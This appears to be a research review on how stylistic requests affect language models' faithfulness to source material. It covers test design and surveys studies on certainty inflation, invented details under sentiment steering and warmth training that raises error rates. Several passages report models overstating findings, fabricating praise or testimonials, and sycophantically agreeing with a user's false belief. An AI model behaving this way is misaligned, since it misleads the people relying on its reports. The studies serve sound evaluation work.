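This test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points, according to Miller's formula for sample size. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same reliability would take about 650 sources, if the two conditions gave different results on a similar share of them.

A language model's output varies between runs, so having it write five texts per condition would give 1,000 pairs, but the five pairs from each source would not be independent. If the model invents something for the blank Friday once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, all five texts would be the same, and the extra four would add no information. Counting them anyway would make the split 150 to 60, and McNemar's test would give 38.6, with a p-value below one in a billion.

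The simplest remedy is to average the five results for each source and then analyse the 200 averages. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole sources with all their texts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases for the same reason. Mistakes here can be large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles both the pairing and the repeats, as long as the data identify each text's source.

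Repeats are still useful because they reduce the random variation between texts. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports standard errors of about 4% with pairing alone and 1–2% when the researcher also averages repeated answers. But repeats can't remove the variation between sources, so beyond some point it's better to add more records.

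Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. For example, Belem and colleagues found that their models distorted certainty more often when they always chose the most likely next word.

### Testing the test

Before trusting any difference between conditions, the researcher should run the plain condition twice and compare the two sets of texts as if one were styled. Kaplan calls this a null test. The difference should be close to zero, and the test also shows how often two texts from the same source disagree by chance. In the invented results, 12 sources had an error only in the plain text. A null test might well find a similar number with an error only in the first set, and a similar number with an error only in the second.

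The opposite check is a positive control, a condition with a known effect. For example, the model could be told to add two invented details to every report. If the checker then found no increase in errors, it would be no use for lyrical texts either. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of which papers models cite, has a control of this kind. Paraphrases by four models left the results almost unchanged, and only paraphrases that had shifted the meaning altered them.

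When a test finds no effect, it matters how large an effect it could have missed. An interval from −2 to 2 points is good evidence that style makes little difference to the error rate, while one from −8 to 10 is hardly any evidence. The researcher should also count each type of error separately, because a total can hide a change. Lyrical prose might add unsupported causes without making wrong numbers more common. Kaplan fine-tuned models on harmful advice and found that their behaviour shifted clearly in some respects, though a single overall score would have missed it. But with many types of error and several conditions, some differences will look significant by chance, so it's best to choose one main comparison in advance, preferably strong style against rewording, and to correct the others for the number of tests.

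### What to disclose

A published test of this kind should give:

- the model's exact version and settings, and the full text of every instruction, including any system prompt
- how the researcher chose the sources, and how many had missing values, dull results or a clash with the requested mood
- the number of full matches, partial matches, refusals and unfinished texts in each condition, with the number of figures per hundred words
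- the average length, number of claims and coverage in each condition
- error rates per claim and per text, by type of error, with and without disputed figures of speech
- the checker's sensitivity and specificity for each style
- the number of sources and of texts per source, the paired difference with its confidence interval, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect
- the results of the null test and the positive control
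- which comparison the researcher chose in advance
- the sources, texts and verdicts themselves, so that someone who reads "the river answered" differently can count again.

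## What goes wrong when source material is put into another style?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model writes up the same data twice, once plainly and once in a poetic, metaphorical or emotive style, and each version is checked claim by claim. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models rewrote scientific findings as news, rebuilt abstracts from notes, or summarised articles in a happier or gloomier tone. These experiments compared the model's text with a supplied source, so they measured grounding, or part of it, rather than factuality.

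### From "may" to "is"

The most thorough of them is the study by Belem and colleagues, which, as discussed earlier, shows why a test of style needs a rewording control. It covers only one kind of error, a change in how sure a text sounds. In one example, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, among other possibilities. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the definite cause, which could lead a doctor who read only the paraphrase to start treating the patient for it.

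Belem and colleagues call this certainty distortion and define it as follows:

> δ = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source
>
> certainty distortion = share of rewrites in which δ is not zero

They had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, without telling it which was the original, and rate on a five-point scale which one stated the main finding with more certainty. They didn't score each text separately because existing programs for doing so rated nearly everything as highly certain. The model made each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and they counted the pair as a tie if the two answers pointed in opposite directions.

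To validate this checker, they collected judgements of 240 pairs from 129 people, who agreed only weakly with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The model's answers correlated with the consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person, where 1 is perfect. The model is therefore a better guide than a single reader to how readers in general would take a sentence, but it's still a noisy measure of something people find hard to judge. Because even a slight perceived difference counts as distortion, comparisons between conditions are safer than the absolute rates.

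Five models each paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from X-ray reports, at least half of which contained a hedge such as "suggests". They also rewrote the scientific findings as if reporting them in the *New York Times*, and the X-ray sentences in simple language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original. The last row gives simple means of the five models.

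| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |
| Average | 50.6 | 64.3 | 29.7 | 20.7 |

Compared with ordinary paraphrase, news style raised the rate by about 14 points, while simple language for patients lowered it by 9, with reductions in four of the five models. So a change of register doesn't automatically make a model less faithful, at least in this respect. Claude and Gemini used phrases common in science journalism, such as "Researchers have discovered", which presented tentative results as established. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases like "We find", and the certainty of its text shifted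 less.

Journalists also change the stated certainty of findings, but apparently less often than the models. The same checker found such a change in 23.9% of the journalists' news texts about these findings. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had other goals and may have known more than the single sentence the models received.

Only some of these changes are grounding errors. If a source says that a drug causes headaches and the rewrite says that it may cause them, the source still supports the weaker claim, although the rewrite misleads the reader about the evidence. The clear errors are the changes that make a finding sound more certain. In news style, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to 49.6% of the findings and GPT-5.4 nano to 23.2%, so the rate of unsupported claims is well below the headline rate of 75%, but still high.

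Most of the models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano on the scientific findings and Llama 3.3 on both kinds of source. The sentences' original certainty could explain part of such an imbalance, because a heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain and a confident one can hardly become more certain. But even when the researchers compared equally large groups of both on the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain sentences and weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

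Differences in length did not fully explain the shifts in certainty, even though dropping a hedge makes a sentence shorter. Belem and colleagues also asked the models about the scientific claims directly and found no meaningful correlation between the models' answers and how they changed the certainty, so the models weren't just strengthening claims they appeared to agree with.

### Repeated rewriting, bigger models and longer texts

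People often have a model rewrite a text more than once, for example to summarise a report, then shorten it, then make it more vivid. To see whether the errors build up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

Most of the damage to scientific findings came in the first round of paraphrasing, but damage to X-ray sentences kept growing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed nearly flat for all the models. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones (4.84 per 100 words, against 1.54), so each paraphrase had more of them to remove. This plausibly explains the difference, though the study doesn't establish it.

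Larger models did better in only some families. In news style, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version (46.1% against 44.3%). On paraphrases of X-ray sentences, Opus was barely better than Haiku. No model got below 39.5% on news or 11% on the medical paraphrases.

Most people who want a lyrical version of something will supply more than one sentence, so the researchers also had the models paraphrase, simplify or summarise 500 whole abstracts and the full findings of 800 X-ray reports. The checker first had to find the part of the new text that matched each original claim. It flagged a change of certainty in 15–25% of the matched claims from the abstracts and 2–5% of those from the X-ray reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These rates of change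 are much lower than those for single sentences, but the researchers had done only a small check of the matching step and describe the results as initial evidence.

### Does it help to tell the model to be careful?

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one on top of another, telling the model to keep the meaning intact, not to add unsupported content, and not to shift the certainty. Together they lowered the average rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

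The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but the bias towards certainty remained. Only the third brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, and even then about 40% of the rewrites differed from their source in certainty.

The three extra instructions also removed nearly all of the difference between news style and paraphrase. Without them, news style was 13.7 points worse than paraphrase, and with all three it was 1.8 points worse. Nearly all the remaining loss came from rewording the sentence, which paraphrase also involves. This would make sense if a model responds to a request for a style as if it allowed overstatement, and stops when told that it doesn't. A request for lyric prose might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested that.

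The careful versions may have been more faithful because they were less like news. Something similar probably happened in a competition on simplifying scientific text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes a system entered in that competition, in which Llama 3.3 received a simplified text together with its source and had to correct whatever the source didn't support.

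For one set of simplified texts, the revision raised BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference version, from 7.63 to 15.00. Marturi and Elwazzan take the higher scores as a sign of better fidelity, but shared wording is a poor measure of faithfulness. The revised texts also kept more of the original wording, and the main score for simplification quality tended to fall, in one case from 42.98 to 33.41. The model may have removed false statements, or moved the text back towards the source and undone some of the simplification.

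### Missing numbers and added significance

A rewrite can change more than certainty. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) made a broader but cruder check in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a study mainly about whether software can detect AI-written text. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which produced 91,953 usable rewrites. They needed to know whether these rewrites kept the original content.

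Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of points. In a second request, which contained the points but not the abstract, it had to expand them into a new abstract of up to 250 words for the general reader. The prompt's wording for this was "enriching them into a detailed, structured narrative".

A program then checked whether each number in the original reappeared in the restyled version. The average share of numbers kept ranged from 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90.4% for Meta's newer Muse-Glimmer. For capitalised terms, a rough stand-in for names, the average share ranged from 70.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 87.0% for Qwen2.5.

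These averages flatter the models, because an abstract without any numbers automatically scored 100%, and about a third of the abstracts had none. Leaving those out gives a lower figure for Llama 4 Maverick:

> (0.748 − 0.323) / 0.677 = 0.63

By the same calculation, Muse-Glimmer kept about 86% of the numbers in abstracts that had any. For capitalised terms, the corrected range is about 66% to 85%. The program also wrongly counted some details as lost because it required an exact match. For example, it counted 0.37 as lost if the model had written 37%.

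A missing number is an omission and adds no false claim. But 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than the originals, so many of them had lost details and gained words. To find out what else had changed, Nakajima and a research assistant separately read 80 rewrites, made by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick from the same 40 abstracts, and noted any pattern that recurred. Several of their examples are grounding errors:

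- *Added procedure.* One rewrite described a titration, a laboratory method for measuring concentration, that the abstract never mentioned.
- *Altered subject.* A finding about Eurasians as a whole became one about "Europeans and East Asians".
- *Lost hedge.* The abstract said that something increased weakly, and the rewrite left out "weakly".
- *Added background.* "The hippocampus" gained an explanation that this part of the brain is critical for learning and memory. This is true, but a strict count would still call it unsupported.
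- *Added significance.* One rewrite ended by saying that the work shed new light on the history of human migration and settlement, which its source had not claimed.

The last of these is the most relevant to literary writing. An abstract is supposed to end with why the work matters, and a model can easily invent such a statement if its notes don't contain one. A lyrical account of a river over a week also needs an ending, and a table of water levels doesn't provide one.

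We can't tell from the list how common any of these errors are, because the two readers recorded patterns without counting them. Both noticed the missing details, but only one noted the added content, the lost hedges and the added significance. There was also no control with a plainer instruction, so the errors could come from the style, from rewriting in general, or from the two-step method. The method is a likely cause, because a model that has to enrich a list of notes without seeing the original document can only add material from elsewhere.

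Nakajima and Mizuno also measured each rewrite's overall similarity to its source by using another model to convert both texts into vectors, then comparing the vectors. The averages ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Two unrelated abstracts scored about 0.11. Such a score can show that a text is still about the same study, but it's of little use for finding grounding errors, because dropping a word like "weakly" hardly changes what a text is about.

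### When the source is wrong

A model can also be unfaithful to its source by correcting the source's errors. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the essay correctly describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so a teacher who read only the summary would think the student knew the subject.

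To measure this, the researchers replaced the names of people, places and other things in 1,000 Wikipedia passages with false ones. One method added random noise to the vector that represents a name and picked the word nearest to the result. The other had a language model choose a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the altered passages. A program counted a correction when the summary left out the false name and included the true one, which the model had never been shown.

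With the first method, GPT-4o corrected 5.35% of the altered names and GPT-4.1 about 6%. These rates include names that the summaries left out, so the correction rate was higher among the points they did mention. GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of the altered names in the first quarter of a passage but only 0.97% of those in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models attend more to the beginning, or that Wikipedia puts its key facts there. The summaries may also cover the end in less detail.

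The larger models did worse in this test. GPT-4o mini made about half as many corrections as GPT-4o, and the smallest Llama made about half as many as the 8-billion-parameter one, presumably because smaller models know fewer of the true names. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text and no inside knowledge roughly halved their correction rates.

Nobody asked these models for a particular style, so the study can't show whether a literary request makes such corrections more or less common. But they happen even under plain instructions, which is another reason for a test of style to include a plain condition. A factuality checker would be the wrong tool for that test, because it would score the summary of the Confucius essay above a faithful one.

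*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of how training affects faithfulness, labels the harmful cases separately from the acceptable ones. If a document says that 2 + 2 = 5 and the summary reports that a study confirmed 2 + 2 = 4, the model has silently replaced the claim. A summary that reports the original claim and adds a clearly separate note that it seems wrong gets a different label, because the reader learns both things. A poem, unlike a plain report, has no obvious place for such a note unless the model adds one underneath, so a model writing in verse may have to choose between repeating an error and concealing it.

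### Summaries steered towards a mood

The experiments so far changed the style through instructions. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, changed it by steering, which avoids any doubt about how the model interpreted a request. To make a vector for positive sentiment, they recorded a model's activations on 100 pairs of short texts that differed mainly in whether they were positive or negative, and took the average difference:

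> steering vector = average of (activations on the positive text − activations on the negative text)

They added this vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to the model's activations while it wrote a summary. A positive λ pushes the summary towards positive sentiment, and a negative λ towards negative sentiment. They made other vectors for readability, toxicity and topic, and tried them on 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Above a strength of about 2, the summaries began to lose coherence, and at the highest strengths some repeated the same few words. The errors relevant here appeared at lower strengths, while the text still read well.

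Braun and colleagues call these errors attribute-congruent hallucinations, because the model makes up facts to fit the attribute it is steered towards. One article they had the model summarise was about the airline Finnair, which said after the loss of flight MH17 that it didn't fly over Ukraine, and then had to admit that it did. The unsteered summary reported the criticism and the apology. The story contained little good news, so when the model was steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it made up the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

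In a small human evaluation of 25 samples chosen at random from a set of news articles, the unsteered summaries from the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, contained 4 contradictions with the source. Steering it towards negative sentiment raised the count to 10, and towards positive sentiment to 9. Steering for readability, which mainly affects vocabulary and sentence structure, gave 7 and 5. Llama 3.1 8B had only 1 contradiction without steering, 3 and 4 with the two kinds of sentiment, and 2 when steered towards more complex language.

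The differences are all in the same direction, but the counts are very small. If each contradiction was in a different summary, then 10 of the 25 summaries steered towards negative sentiment had one, compared with 4 of 25 without steering. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a probability of 0.11 that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. For the most important comparison here, 10 for sentiment against 7 for readability, the probability is 0.55. Braun and colleagues write that the rates for sentiment were significantly higher, but 25 samples are too few to establish that, and a larger study might well find a real difference or none.

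The evaluation also counted only contradictions, so it would miss claims that can add a mood but that the source neither supports nor denies. Another article was about a huge hamburger that a French restaurateur had named after the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. When steering and the prompt both called for negative sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B described the burger as "a cynical attempt to capitalize" on the player's fame and wrote that the restaurateur cared more about profit than good food. The neutral summary contains neither claim. The second is a statement about a living person's motives, although a literal-minded checker might dismiss both as opinion.

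Steering at this strength disturbs the model quite heavily, so the extra errors might come from the disturbance rather than the mood. Braun and colleagues found that asking for a sentiment or reading level in the prompt had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, although it changed the style less than steering did, especially in small models. This is only mildly reassuring for people who just write prompts, because the hand count covered only steering, and the quality of the prompted summaries was judged with automatic scores for fluency and overlap with a reference summary. A single invented compliment would probably have little effect on those scores.

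### Writing from tables

A table of river levels, unlike an article, has no sentences for a model to borrow, so the model has to supply all the wording and the connections between the facts. Researchers call this task data-to-text generation.

Early systems turned data into text in stages. One component chose which facts to include, another planned the sentences, and the last one put the plan into words, often with templates that experts had written. A different style would only have required different templates in the last stage, after the facts were fixed. The text could be dull, but there was little opportunity for made-up facts to get in. Later neural systems did everything in one step, so researchers had to find other ways to keep them faithful, such as a mechanism for copying words directly from the data.

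In *Stylized Data-to-Text Generation*, Jing, Song and colleagues (2023) added a style requirement to the task of turning data into text. Their system wrote advertisements for Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, from lists of product attributes. The text had to be consistent with the data, whether it was formal, for a product page, or informal, for a presenter to read out in a live broadcast.

Their own example shows how hard it is to match a style while staying faithful to the data. The data describe a facial cleanser that foams, contains amino acids, removes blackheads and has a built-in bubble maker. The formal advertisement says that it works with long-term use, which isn't in the data. In the informal one, the speaker says she tried the product herself and was amazed. Informal advertisements often make such claims, so the invented experience is arguably part of the style. But a language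 model can't have tried the product, and a system trained on advertisements like these would learn to write false testimonials along with the chatty vocabulary.

Jing and colleagues had to solve two other problems that would also affect a test of literary prose. First, they specified the style with an example text, which has content as well as style. If a model writes a river report in the style of a poem that mentions willows, the report may mention willows too. The system tried to filter out the example's content and keep only its style. Second, the training data seldom had both formal and informal texts for the same product, so comparing styles would also mean comparing products.

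More recent work again tests whether models stick to the data at all. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives models facts as triples (a subject, a relation and an object), some of which deliberately contradict common knowledge. The models write them up in English and other languages, including Czech and Upper Sorbian. A language model judge then scores the texts for faithfulness and is told to treat every triple as true, even if it is nonsense. If the data give the dates of something as 2000 to 1900, a sentence that repeats those dates counts as fully faithful.

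In one variation, the prompt includes a warning that some inputs are intentionally wrong and an instruction to express them exactly as given. The study doesn't use a literary style, but its design would be easy to adapt to one. A researcher could change Thursday's river level from 1.8 m to 18 m and check whether a model corrects the figure without comment, notes that it looks odd or reports it as given, first in a plain report and then in lyric prose.

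### Which styles do the most harm?

The studies differ too much to compare their error rates directly. Some counted shifts in certainty, while others counted missing numbers or contradictions, and most of the models were small or have since been replaced. But similar errors appear in several of the studies.

The most common error is overstatement. Belem and colleagues measured it directly, and readers of the rewritten abstracts noticed it without looking for it. It also occurs in the steered summaries. In one neutral summary, the president of the World Bank warns that the United States is days away from causing an economic disaster unless it raises its debt limit. With both steering and a prompt pushing it towards complex language, Llama 3.2 3B wrote that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". Its next sentence still reported the president's warning, but the "unless" was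 gone. The change was meant to affect only difficulty, but the grand vocabulary made the claim stronger. Lyrical prose also tends to use words like "calamity".

The other frequent error is added interpretation, such as the closing remark about human migration, the restaurateur's greed and the presenter's delight with her cleanser. Rewrites often omit numbers but seem to change few of them. Priest's audit of rewritten bank complaints found very few changed amounts of money.

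Styles that carry an evaluation seem riskier than styles that only change the wording. News style made scientific findings sound more certain, while the X-ray sentences drifted less when put into simple language for patients than when paraphrased. In both Llama models, steering for sentiment produced more contradictions than steering for readability. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the first involves different sources as well as different styles, and the second rests on a handful of errors.

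Evaluation plausibly matters because a request for optimism is easy to satisfy honestly only if the source contains good news, whereas a request for shorter words can be met whatever the source says. Braun and colleagues propose that models invent details to resolve such conflicts between the requested mood and the source. Their counts don't separate articles that suited the mood from those that clashed with it, so the idea remains untested. If it's right, positive steering should do little harm to a summary of a cheerful article but a lot to one about Finnair.

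It would also mean that "literary" is too broad a category to have a single error rate. Asking for short lines and fresh verbs would be closer to changing readability, and the main risk would be the one that comes with any rewording. In the scientific sentences, that risk was larger than the extra effect of news style. Asking for an elegy is closer to steering for sentiment. An elegy needs a loss, and if the source reports only that a river rose by 0.6 m in four days, the model may invent one.

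## Does a warm tone or a persona make models less accurate?

Most experiments on tone and accuracy have a model answer questions from memory while sounding friendlier, colder or briefer than usual. They measure factuality, so they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness to a source, but they are useful here because they are much larger than most experiments on rewriting. Two of the research teams disagree about whether the style causes the errors, and any test of literary prose will face the same question.

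### Training models to sound warm

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 ChatGPT replies, and told GPT-4o to make each reply warmer, for example with more empathy and more informal language, without changing its meaning or facts. They then compared each original model with a version trained twice on the rewritten conversations, because further training added little warmth.

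Both versions wrote free-form answers to four sets of questions. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements. The warm models made more errors on all four sets.

| Test | What the user asks | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 8.4 |
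| Disinfo | Requests that promote conspiracy theories and other falsehoods | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge questions | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an estimated 7.43 points on average, after controlling for the model and the task. This is a large increase for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

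The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

The finding about agreeing with users' mistakes is the most relevant to grounding, because a request for a report can also contain a mistake. Someone might ask for a comforting note to residents about the river going down when the record shows it rising. A model given the record may resist the mistake better than one relying on memory, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this.

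### What else could explain the errors?

The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. The error rate rose by about 0.32 points for every 100 fewer characters, so the 143-character gap would account for less than half a point. When the researchers included length in their analysis, warmth still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

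The fine-tuning may also have damaged the models' general abilities. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only the smallest model, Llama 8B, did notably worse, losing 8.6 points on MMLU.

The training texts could also have made the models less accurate. GPT-4o was told to make each reply warmer while keeping the facts, and in the experiments on rewriting, models often altered claims when given this kind of task. If GPT-4o did so here, the models learned from replies that were less accurate as well as warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 random rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set could still contain changed facts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

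As their most important control, they had the same replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. If fine-tuning on these conversations had itself raised error rates, the cold models should have got worse too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, significantly so in 79% of them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had reported this control for only two models, neither of them GPT-4o.

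### Training without a change of tone

Training a model on cold replies also changes its tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore argue that the comparison also needs a model trained on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. The training conversations are often long and cover many subjects, whereas most of the tests are single questions with a right answer. This mismatch, known as distribution shift, could make a fine-tuned model worse at the tests whatever its tone.

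Shi and colleagues collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and made three versions of them. They left ChatGPT's replies unchanged in the first, rewrote them with the earlier study's warmth instructions in the second, and adapted their tone to the subject in the third. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the three question sets that both teams scored for correct answers.

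| Model | TriviaQA, unchanged | TriviaQA, warm | TruthfulQA, unchanged | TruthfulQA, warm | MedQA, unchanged | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

On average, training on warm replies did no more harm than training on the unchanged ones. The unchanged replies also caused losses about as large as those Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. On some other tests, the unchanged replies did more harm. For example, DeepSeek's score on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% after training on the unchanged replies, and to 59% after training on the warm ones.

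The averages don't show some differences between models. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost four points more than the unchanged versions, while the warm version of DeepSeek lost nine points less. A four-point difference is only 20 of the 500 questions, so it could be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously attribute the losses to both the choice of tone and the mismatch between the training data and the tests.

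### Does the cold-style control answer the objection?

The comparison with the cold models answers the simplest form of the objection. The cold and warm models were trained on the same conversations, and for Qwen 32B and Llama 70B the training settings were also the same. The cold versions didn't generally lose accuracy, so training on conversations of this kind, whatever their tone, can't be enough to cause the loss in those two models.

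But a cold style could be helping the models. Suppose that training on the conversations lowers accuracy by six points in any tone, and that learning to answer directly raises it by six. The cold models would then match the originals and the warm models would score six points lower, even though warmth had no effect. This is a realistic possibility, because Llama 70B improved slightly after cold training. To rule it out, Ibrahim and colleagues would have needed to train a version on the unchanged replies, which they didn't do. They acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

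The result for GPT-4o is weaker evidence than the other two. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service let the researchers adjust it only through a multiplier. They set the multiplier to 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was less stable. The lower learning rate might have done less damage regardless of tone.

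The experiment by Shi and colleagues has its own limits as a reply:

- It used much more training. Each model saw 15,870 conversations once, where Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,617 twice, so it went through nearly five times as many. The learning rate was also twice that of the earlier study's open models. Both would tend to increase any damage from the data.
- All three models were small. Llama 8B was also the only model in the earlier study that lost general knowledge, so small models may be easier to damage.
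- ChatGPT wrote the unchanged replies in 2023 or earlier, and the warm ones are later rewrites. The two sets may differ in quality as well as tone.
- The tests left less room for warmth to show. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a model that only has to pick an option can't soften a correction or hedge. The warm models in the earlier study also did well on multiple-choice questions.

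TriviaQA still required written answers, but Shi and colleagues accepted only those that matched the expected wording after minor tidying. They point out that this can penalize correct answers that are worded differently. A chatty model may well score lower for this reason even if its answers are just as accurate.

Both teams found that models fine-tuned to be warm usually got worse at answering questions from memory. They disagree about how much of the drop in accuracy is due to warmth. For small models with heavy training, the training data alone could explain most of it. For the larger models, warmth is the better explanation so far, but neither team has compared warm training with training on unchanged replies. Neither team trained separate versions of the same model on unchanged, cold and warm replies and then graded their free-text answers.

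A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that models can learn a warm tone with little loss of accuracy. They built a set of 4,803 examples, many from the training portions of the collections they used for testing, and had GPT-4o answer every one warmly. After training on these, the three models lost at most three points on TriviaQA and two on TruthfulQA and MedQA.

However, the same warm training lowered scores by 9 to 23 points on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. When the models were instead trained on answers GPT-4o wrote in a tone suited to each subject, two lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. MASK has only 125 questions, but all three models scored lower with the warm training than with the tone-matched training. Without a neutral version, the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from warmth.

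### Asking for warmth in a system prompt

Someone who wants a literary report is more likely to prompt a model than to fine-tune one. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt for the three larger models, accuracy fell less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and tests. But when the user had stated a wrong belief, the error rate still rose by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B.

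Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four of them are in the table:

- *Minimal* asks for direct, accurate answers without emotional language.
- *Extreme empathy* makes emotional connection the highest priority.
- *Global warmth* comes from the earlier study and tells the model to write like the user's closest friend.
- *Selective empathy* keeps warmth for emotional subjects and says never to sacrifice accuracy for it.

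The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Minimal | Extreme empathy | Global warmth | Selective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 73.2 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 91.5 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.4 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39.0 | 39.0 | 64.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical reasoning | 43.4 | 33.7 | 21.7 | 46.0 |

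GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA under the global warmth prompt, and the selective prompt avoided the loss. The amount of warmth doesn't explain the difference, because the extreme empathy prompt lowered the score by only about one point, even though a judge rated the model's answers to counselling questions as more empathetic under that prompt (4.73 out of 5) than under global warmth (4.34). The global prompt also asks for a casual, conversational style, so strict answer matching may have caused some of the loss.

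On Llama, the same prompt raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% and halved the score for medical reasoning. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed instructions happened to help a weaker model organise its working. If so, the gain had little to do with warmth. Instruction length could also affect the results of a test of literary prose if the style instruction is much longer than the plain one, so the plain condition may need neutral text of similar length.

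The minimal and selective prompts also tell the model to be accurate, while the global warmth prompt doesn't. GPT-4o-mini may have done better under the selective prompt because of that instruction, rather than because it used warmth selectively. In the rewriting experiments, explicit instructions about accuracy similarly removed most of the difference between news style and ordinary paraphrase.

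### Giving a model a personality without a prompt

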